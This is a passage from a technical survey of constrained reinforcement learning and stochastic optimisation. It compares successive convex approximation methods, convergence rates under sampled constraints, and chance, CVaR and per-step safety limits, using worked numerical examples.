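Ye and Cui tested the method on five pairs of radio transmitters and receivers, maximising the total data rate while guaranteeing each pair a minimum expected rate. The method took an average of 1,956 updates to come within 2% of the final solution over 50 random channel sequences, against 2,390 for CSSCA. With stricter constraints that each involve only one transmitter, a parallel version took 123 updates against 725. Ye and Cui attribute the gains to solving one kind of subproblem throughout, but the parallel version also uses a more flexible surrogate for the objective, which may explain part of the larger gain.

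### Keeping old experience

An agent that learns on a real system has to pay for every new sample. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Successive Convex Approximation Based Off-Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapt CSSCA to this setting by reusing old samples. Their algorithm, SCAOPO, limits the long-run average cost per step. It learns from one continuing run and stores the latest 2T steps. Each update does the following:

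1. The agent takes one or more steps with its current policy, and these replace the oldest steps in the store.
2. It estimates the expected cost as the average over the store.
3. For T of the stored steps, it estimates Q by adding up the costs of T consecutive steps, starting with that one, after subtracting the estimated average from each.
4. It multiplies each estimate of Q by ∇log π(a|s), calculated for the current θ, and averages the results to get the slope.

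The rest of the update is the same as in CSSCA.

The estimates are biased because older policies produced most of the stored steps, and SCAOPO doesn't reweight them. Pooling runs from distant policies can hide a violation, as it did in the pillar problem for θ = 2 and θ = 1.3. But if the stored runs come from values of θ spread evenly between 1.30 and 1.32, the error is only about 0.002. SCAOPO's step sizes shrink, so the stored policies become more alike over time. Tian and colleagues bound the bias by how far the policy has recently moved, plus a term for how quickly the influence of the environment's earlier state fades. If T grows like log t, the bias shrinks fast enough for the averaged estimates to approach the true cost and slope.

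If the algorithm starts from a feasible point and its first step is small enough, then with probability one, every limit point that meets the Slater condition is stationary. From an infeasible start, the algorithm may get stuck, as CSSCA can.

The theorem also avoids the awkward smoothness condition that Yu and colleagues place on each sampled cost. Tian and colleagues instead require the expected cost and the policy to be smooth.

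One test of SCAOPO used a base station with eight antennas and four users. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, had to minimise power while keeping each user's average delay below a limit. With 100 new steps per update and 3,000 in the store, SCAOPO converged almost as fast as a version that collected 3,000 fresh steps per update, so it needed about a thirtieth of the new data. It also used much less power than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian version of the policy gradient algorithm PPO, while meeting the delay limit. Results on a regulator with 15 state variables were similar. In these tests the store had a fixed size, although the theorem requires it to grow.

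### Training the critic alongside the policy

Adding up T costs gives a noisy estimate of Q. *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) replaces this estimate with a neural-network critic's prediction. Its algorithm, SLDAC, trains the critic for only one or a few steps before each policy update, whereas many actor-critic methods train it almost to convergence, which takes a lot of data. To steady the predictions, SLDAC computes the policy gradient from a second critic, whose weights are a running average of the first critic's.

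The critic is therefore always somewhat out of date. Wang and colleagues split its error into three parts. One comes from the small number of training steps and one from changes in the policy, and both vanish if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. The third comes from the critic's limited width m and shrinks only like m^(−1/6)·√(log m). The limit points satisfy the KKT conditions up to an error of this size, although the paper's abstract mentions only convergence to a KKT point. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this error requires a critic 64 times as wide.

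This theorem provides a version of what the actor-critic algorithm of Yu and colleagues lacked. But it assumes that a linear approximation of the critic, close to its initial weights, can represent the correct Q for every policy. Its step-size conditions are also restrictive. In Wang and colleagues' example, the ratio of the policy's step size to the averaging weight is proportional to t^(−0.06), so the ratio takes more than 10¹⁶ updates to fall to a tenth of its initial value. Wang and colleagues relax these conditions in their experiments.

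The hardest of their three tasks comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems. A car must push a box to a goal while keeping its average cost below 0.025. It incurs a cost of 1 for entering a hazardous area and 10 for touching a pillar. Each update used 10,000 new steps and a store of 30,000. Averaged over ten random seeds, SLDAC met the limit and earned the most reward. PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit but earned less. SCAOPO's average reward was negative, and Wang and colleagues report that CPO failed. In the power-control task, five critic steps per update worked almost as well as ten. Wang and colleagues tuned most of SLDAC's step sizes for fast convergence and don't say whether they tuned the other methods as carefully.

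They also write that the policy updates of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian make them "only suitable for simple convex constraints". Their claim resembles the 2019 remark by Yu and colleagues, but is about reinforcement learning methods. It is too strong, because PPO-Lagrangian met the limit with a neural-network policy in their own car experiment. Both methods do lack a proof that they converge under nonconvex constraints.

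### A running gradient without the lag

Neither SCAOPO nor SLDAC has a bound on the number of policy updates. Idrees, Arora and Rajawat (2024) prove such a bound for a related algorithm, CoSTA, in *Constrained Stochastic Recursive Momentum Successive Convex Approximation*. CoSTA handles nonconvex constraints, but they have to be known exactly, and only the objective E[f(x, ξ)] is stochastic.

Because its running average lags behind, CSSCA needs steps that are small compared with its averaging weight. CoSTA corrects the average at every update:

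z_new = ∇f(x, ξ) + (1 − β)(z_old − ∇f(x_old, ξ)).

It computes the gradient with the same sample ξ at both the current and the previous point. The difference between the two gradients estimates how much the true gradient has changed, and much of the noise cancels because both use the same ξ.

Suppose the sampled gradient is 2x + ξ, where ξ has mean zero, and the running estimate equals the true gradient, 2, at x = 1. The algorithm then moves to x = 0.9, where the true gradient is 1.8. With β = 0.1, an ordinary running average becomes 1.98 + 0.1ξ, which lags the true gradient by 0.18 on average. The corrected average becomes 1.8 + 0.1ξ, which has the same noise but no lag.

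CoSTA can therefore average over a much longer period. It sets β to a multiple of η², where η is the step size, so β eventually becomes much smaller than η, the reverse of what CSSCA requires. Over T updates, the average error in the gradient estimate shrinks like T^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. In the usual convention, CoSTA needs about ε⁻³ samples to reach accuracy ε, while several of the other methods that Idrees and colleagues list need ε⁻⁴. They give CoSTA's rate as ε^(−3/2) because their definition allows the first of the three conditions above to fail by √ε instead of ε.

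Like NOVA, CoSTA needs a feasible start and upper-bound surrogates for the constraints. Its rate also needs a stronger regularity condition. From every feasible point, some direction must reduce all the constraints at or near their limits at a rate of at least some fixed r > 0. Each subproblem then has a strictly feasible point, so its multipliers are at most a constant divided by r². In the pillar problem, r can be at most 0.192, the steepness of D at the edge of the gap. An augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a multiplier with a penalty, has the same rate under a slightly weaker condition, but its bound contains an unknown constant.

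Idrees and colleagues tested CoSTA on planning paths for two vehicles through uncertain ocean currents. The energy use is random, but the obstacle's position is known, so the problem fits their assumptions. They report that CoSTA performed better than CSSCA, with nearly the same computing time per update.

A CMDP with a sampled cost limit doesn't fit them, and even the corrected gradient is harder to calculate for such a CMDP. The previous policy would have produced different runs, so evaluating a new run at the old θ requires probability weights. For a pillar run sampled at θ = 1.5 and evaluated at θ = 1.6, the weight is between 0.85 and 1.04, which is harmless, but the weights for long runs can be far larger.

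### Rates when the constraint is sampled

Recent methods with proven convergence rates for sampled nonconvex constraints mostly assume weak convexity. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex. Any function whose gradient changes at a bounded rate is weakly convex. In the pillar problem, adding 0.125θ² to D is enough to make it convex.

The table converts the rates to the usual convention and omits constants and logarithms. The last column shows which methods were designed for CMDPs. Of the methods new to this section, *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (2025) and *A SPIDER-type stochastic subgradient method for expectation-constrained nonconvex nonsmooth optimization* (2025) use penalties, while *Adaptive directional decomposition methods for nonconvex constrained optimization* (2025)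 samples only the objective.

| Method | Constraint | Start and regularity | Work for accuracy ε | For CMDPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Cui | Sampled, nonconvex | Any start; slack must vanish | No rate | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Sampled, nonconvex | Feasible start; Slater condition at the limit | No rate | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Sampled, nonconvex | Feasible start; Slater condition at the limit; wide critic | No rate | Yes |
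| Idrees and colleagues | Exact, nonconvex | Feasible start; constraints fall at rate r in some direction | ε⁻³ samples | No |
| *Adaptive directional decomposition* | Exact, nonconvex | Strong regularity condition | ε⁻³ objective gradients, ε⁻² constraint evaluations | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Sampled equalities, nonconvex | Singular values of the Jacobian stay away from zero | ε⁻⁶ samples | No |
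| *Single-loop Algorithms* | Sampled, weakly convex | Large enough penalty | ε⁻⁶ updates | No |
| *A SPIDER-type method* | Sampled, weakly convex | Regularity condition on the constraint | ε⁻⁴ subgradients, ε⁻⁶ constraint evaluations | No |

Estimating the constraint takes many samples. The SPIDER-type method takes an occasional large batch and uses smaller ones to track changes in between, but it still needs more samples to estimate the constraint's value than its slope. Shen and colleagues' method needs only about ε⁻² updates, but each takes up to about ε⁻⁴ samples, for a total of up to about ε⁻⁶. At ε = 0.01, that is a trillion samples, whereas ε⁻³ would be a million. By comparison, Wagner and colleagues trained each of their robot agents for 20 million steps. The powers of ε are worst-case bounds that omit constants, so a method may need far fewer samples in practice.

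The rates are also not strictly comparable. Several results for weakly convex problems guarantee only a point close to an ε-stationary one. *A Quadratic-Approximation-Based Stochastic Approximation Method for Weakly Convex Stochastic Programming* (2026), which solves strongly convex subproblems much as SCA does, reports a rate of T^(−1/4). At that rate, reducing the constraint violation to ε takes ε⁻⁴ updates. For stationarity, the rate applies to a gradient's squared length, so reducing the length itself to ε takes ε⁻⁸ updates.

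Regularity conditions matter because a penalised problem can have infeasible stationary points. With κ = 10 in the pillar problem, the penalised objective is stationary at the infeasible point p = 0.55, where the expected cost is 0.495. A theorem that guarantees only a stationary point of the penalised problem doesn't rule out this point. *Adaptive directional decomposition* states that the practical applicability of such strong conditions "remains to be fully validated".

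Switching methods avoid choosing a penalty by taking a step to improve the objective when the estimated constraint value is within tolerance, and a step to reduce that value when it isn't. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) allows a weakly convex objective but requires a convex constraint and the Slater condition. Its analysis relies on the average of several nearly feasible points also being nearly feasible, which is true for a convex constraint but not in the pillar problem.

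The general methods that have rates in the table assume that the decision doesn't affect the samples. The penalty method of Wolf and colleagues has a rate for CMDPs, but only finite ones. None of these rates covers a neural-network policy with a sampled cost limit.

Most of the bounds also hold only on average over repeated training. *Prox-PEP* (2026) criticises earlier work for this and gives guarantees that hold with high probability for a single training run. The difference matters for safety because the average excess can be 0.01 when 99 training runs end exactly at the limit and one ends with an expected cost one unit above it.

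## Limits on the probability or the tail of the cost

An average can also hide rare, severe costs within a single policy. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, while another has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so an expected-cost limit allows either both or neither, even if a cost of 100 means a wrecked robot.

Researchers have three main ways to tell such policies apart. Below, C is the total cost of one episode and ℓ is a limit on it.

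- A chance constraint, P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, limits the probability that an episode costs more than ℓ. In finance, the smallest ℓ that satisfies this is called the value at risk.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. A CVaR constraint keeps that average at or below ℓ.
- A limit at every step requires the agent to stay out of unsafe states for the whole episode, either always or with a high probability.

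With ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.02, the second policy satisfies the chance constraint, because only 1% of its episodes cost more than 10. It would still satisfy the constraint if those episodes cost a million each. Half of the worst 2% of its episodes cost 100 and the other half cost nothing, so its CVaR is 50 and it fails the CVaR constraint. Any policy that meets a CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint with the same ℓ and ε.

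None of this makes the allowed set convex in θ. The pillar agent's chance of a collision and its CVaR both depend only on D, so limiting either one still leaves two separate pieces. In terms of visit frequencies, the chance constraint becomes linear if the state includes the cost so far, but a limit on CVaR still doesn't give a convex set. For ε = 0.1, a policy that always costs 10 and one that costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise both have a CVaR of 10, but choosing between them by coin toss before each episode gives a CVaR of 14.5.

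### Smoothing the step

The probability that C > ℓ is the expected value of a step function that is 1 when C > ℓ and 0 otherwise. A chance constraint is therefore an expected-cost constraint whose cost is this step function, evaluated once per episode. The function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

This isn't a problem for an agent that learns from runs, because the policy gradient theorem differentiates the action probabilities and not the cost. It is a problem for methods that differentiate each sampled cost directly, as CSSCA does in wireless problems. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the step with a sigmoid,

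1/(1 + e^(−kx)),

where x is the amount by which the sample exceeds its limit and k sets the sharpness.

If the sigmoid is too shallow, a policy that breaks the probability limit can appear to satisfy it. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a policy's cost exceeds ℓ by 0.01 in 15% of episodes and stays far below ℓ in the rest. With k = 10, each bad episode counts as 0.525 instead of 1, so the smoothed probability is 7.9% and the policy passes. With k = 400, each counts as 0.982, and the smoothed probability is 14.7%, close to the true 15%.

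A sharper sigmoid makes the gradient estimate noisier. The steepest slope is k/4, which rises from 2.5 to 100 in this example, and only samples within a few multiples of 1/k of the limit have a slope much above zero. Most samples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient estimate, and a few contribute a lot. If costs near the limit are spread out evenly, the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to k, so a sigmoid 40 times sharper needs about 40 times as many samples to keep the variance the same. The curvature grows like k². The convergence theorem for CSSCA assumes bounded first and second derivatives, which holds for any fixed k, but it guarantees only a stationary point of the smoothed problem.

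Liu and colleagues tested the method with k = 400 on a base station with three antennas and three users, each of whom needed a minimum signal quality with high probability. Over 5,000 sets of channel estimates, CSSCA met the probability limit in 94.3% of cases, with an average power of 0.49. The Bernstein method, which replaces the probability with a conservative bound, met it in 94.0% of cases but used an average power of 1.82. Adding a search to make the Bernstein method less conservative raised the share to 97.8% and cut the power to 0.33, better than CSSCA on both measures. However, the Bernstein methods work only for Gaussian channel errors, while CSSCA works for any distribution. The averaging weights in this test shrank slightly too slowly for the theorem to apply.

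### Bounding the probability by the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the step function altogether. Cantelli's inequality states that a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ exceeds a limit ℓ > μ with probability at most

σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Requiring this bound to be at most ε gives the constraint μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ. For ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the limit ℓ has to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. If costs were Gaussian, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough.

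This is the tightest bound that uses only the mean and variance. For the policy that costs 100 once in a hundred episodes, with μ = 1 and σ² = 99, the bound on the probability of a cost of at least 100 equals the true probability, 1%. For ℓ = 10, the true probability is still 1%, but the bound is 55%. The constraint therefore rejects many policies that satisfy the chance constraint, and some that satisfy the CVaR constraint. The constraint also isn't convex in visit frequencies. With ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.02, a policy that always costs 0 and one that always costs 9 both pass, but an equal mixture of them has a mean and standard deviation of 4.5 and fails, although it never costs more than 9.

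To use this constraint in a trust-region update like CPO's, Tangri and Calliess need surrogates for both μ and the variance. The variance is E[C²] − μ², and E[C²], unlike the variance, can be written as an expected sum of per-step costs. If the agent has accumulated a cost of y and now incurs c, the square of its total rises by c² + 2yc. For example, costs of 3 and then 4 add 9 and then 16 + 24, which makes 49, the square of 7. So if the state records y (and the current discount), E[C²] is an ordinary expected cost and has the same kind of surrogate as μ.

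The algorithm, Canary, linearises the resulting constraint and adds a second one, μ ≤ ℓ, which Cantelli's inequality requires. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit on the mean, Canary lowers the mean. If only the Cantelli constraint cannot be met, it reduces the violation of that constraint. Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound like CPO's for updates where both constraints can be met, but the bound contains terms in 1/ε and does not account for estimation errors.

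They tested Canary with ε = 0.02 and 30 random seeds on three tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), navigation past hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). In the comparison, CPO used the step function as its cost. CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrain CVaR, the first with a Lagrange multiplier and the second in a trust region. Each cell gives the average violation probability over the second half of training, the share of seeds for which this average was at most 2%, and the average reward.

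| Task | Canary | CPO | CPPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 3.8% / 0% / 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, but its conservatism reduced the reward. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the limit in as many seeds as Canary and got 60% more reward. Tangri and Calliess also chose cost limits that some policy could meet under their own, stricter constraint.

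Even so, the optimiser ended up violating the Cantelli constraint with every seed on EcoAnt and PointGoal. The constraint requires the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean, but it was typically 6.1 above on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The policies mostly met the chance constraint anyway, because Cantelli's inequality allows for far worse cost distributions than the ones that occurred.

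### Conditional value at risk in a trust region

CVaR can also be written as

min over η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε.

For a fixed η, this is another expected cost, so an algorithm can estimate it from samples while adjusting η. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) instead assumes that C is Gaussian, so CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is about 1.65 for the worst 12.5% of episodes, the fraction used in the paper. The algorithm therefore needs the same two quantities as Canary, the expected cost and the expected squared cost, and trains a critic for each.

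Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on the CVaR of a new policy. The bound consists of surrogates for the two quantities plus a term that grows with the distance between the new and old policies. As in CPO, they drop that term and rely on the trust region, so the remaining expression may be lower than the true CVaR. That expression is also nonconvex, so they linearise it. When the subproblem is infeasible, they use a recovery step like CPO's.

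The Gaussian assumption can make the CVaR estimate too high or too low. For the policy that costs 100 once in a hundred episodes, the formula gives a CVaR of 17.4 for the worst 12.5% of episodes, when the true value is 8. For the worst 1%, it gives 27.5, when the true value is 100. The error can be very large far out in the tail. On EcoAnt, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the costs of Tangri and Calliess's trained policies would exceed the limit about once in a billion episodes. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

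Kim and Oh trained three simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding eight hazards, with five random seeds each. They scored each method by its reward divided by one plus the number of violations:

| Robot | TRC (score / CVaR) | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.9 / 0.017 | 8.3 / 0.058 | −0.2 / 0.167 |
| Car | 15.6 / 0.016 | 12.9 / 0.041 | 5.6 / 0.067 |
| Doggo | 11.1 / 0.019 | 6.0 / 0.056 | 10.5 / 0.009 |

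WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that also limits CVaR. Only TRC stayed below the CVaR limit of 0.025 with all three robots. CPO's higher values are unsurprising because it constrained only the mean. A more serious problem is that Kim and Oh calculated the CVaR values in the table with the same Gaussian formula, so we can't tell from them whether the Gaussian assumption was wrong.

TRC was also tested on a real wheeled robot, and this test didn't depend on that formula. After training in simulation, TRC had no collisions in ten episodes and a reward of 12.5. CPO had four collisions and a reward of 3.2, while WCSAC had no collisions but a reward of −0.6. The difference between TRC and CPO is encouraging, but ten episodes are too few to establish a low collision rate. A robot that collides in 26% of episodes would still complete ten without a collision about 5% of the time.

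### Limits at every step

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps is much weaker than a limit on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. If each of 100 steps is unsafe with probability 1%, independently of the others, about 63% of episodes contain at least one unsafe step.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the entire episode to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε. An ordinary expected-cost limit can ensure this. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below ε is enough. Any surrogate for expected costs then applies, but the allowed set is still usually nonconvex in θ.

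The expected-cost limit is cautious when unsafe steps come in clusters. If an agent that enters a hazard always spends ten steps there, the limit allows only ε/10 of episodes to be unsafe. Chen and colleagues show that if episodes are long and the agent may use any policy, the lost reward is at most about λε, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the stricter limit. This bound isn't always small, since λ may grow as ε shrinks. When ε = 0, the expected-cost and probability limits are the same, which is the case SB-TRPO was designed for.

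Chen and colleagues also estimate the gradient of the safety probability directly. Their first estimator multiplies the sum of ∇log π over the episode by 1 if every step was safe and by 0 otherwise. An agent with a 5% chance of becoming unsafe at each of 100 steps completes about one safe episode in 170, and the other episodes contribute nothing to the estimate. A second estimator uses a critic's prediction of the chance of staying safe from each step onwards, so the safe early part of a failed episode still contributes. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance in a simplified version without the ∇log π terms.

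They use these gradients in a Lagrangian method. Like older theory for such methods, their theorem assumes a nearly optimal policy for each multiplier and guarantees safety only on average over the updates.

Naha and Dey (2023), in *Deterministic policy gradient based optimal control with probabilistic constraints*, limit the long-run share of steps on which a linear system leaves its permitted range. If the controller knows the system, it can replace the probability of leaving with the Chernoff bound, which for any s > 0 is

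P(Y ≥ a) ≤ e^(−sa)·E[e^(sY)],

with s chosen to make the right-hand side as small as possible. If it doesn't know the system, it uses the step function and samples. In both cases Naha and Dey add the result to the control cost with a fixed weight, and they don't prove that this solves the constrained problem.

On a simulated drone with a quadratic limit, a standard controller that ignored the limit violated it on 17.2% of steps. The Chernoff version cut this to 6.2% but raised the control cost by 51%. The sampled version did better on both, violating the limit on 4.5% of steps and raising the cost by 27%. Both versions used the same weight, so the looser bound may simply have acted as a heavier penalty. A controller that used the known model to replan at every step had a similar cost to the sampled version and violated the limit on only 1.3% of steps, but it needed far more computation while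 running.

### Why rare events need so many episodes

When an agent estimates a small probability p by counting violations in N independent episodes, the standard error as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

Estimating a probability of p = 0.01 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes 0.99/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 episodes. For p = 0.001 it takes 99,900, while for p = 0.5 it takes only 100. To be within a tenth of the true value 95% of the time, an agent needs nearly four times as many. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each episode, about 37% of 100-episode batches don't contain it, and the estimated gradient is then zero.

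Tangri and Calliess compare how this affects three kinds of constraint. The squared relative error shrinks like 1/(pN) for the step function and like 1/(εN) for CVaR, which uses only the worst fraction ε of episodes. For the Cantelli constraint it shrinks like 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If nearly every episode has some cost, as when the cost is a robot's energy use, f is close to 1 and a strict ε doesn't increase the error. Their measurements on IcyLake fit this pattern. The Cantelli constraint loses this advantage if most episodes cost nothing, as when the cost comes from collisions.

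Their result also assumes a fixed bound on how unevenly the cost is spread across the episodes with nonzero cost. Suppose an ordinary episode costs 1 and one in a hundred costs 100. Every episode has a cost, so f = 1, but the rare episodes account for 99% of E[C²]. Estimating E[C²] to within 10% takes about 9,700 episodes, almost as many as counting the rare episodes directly. If a batch of 100 episodes contains no rare ones, every cost is 1, so the estimated variance is zero and the Cantelli constraint accepts the policy for any limit of 1 or more.
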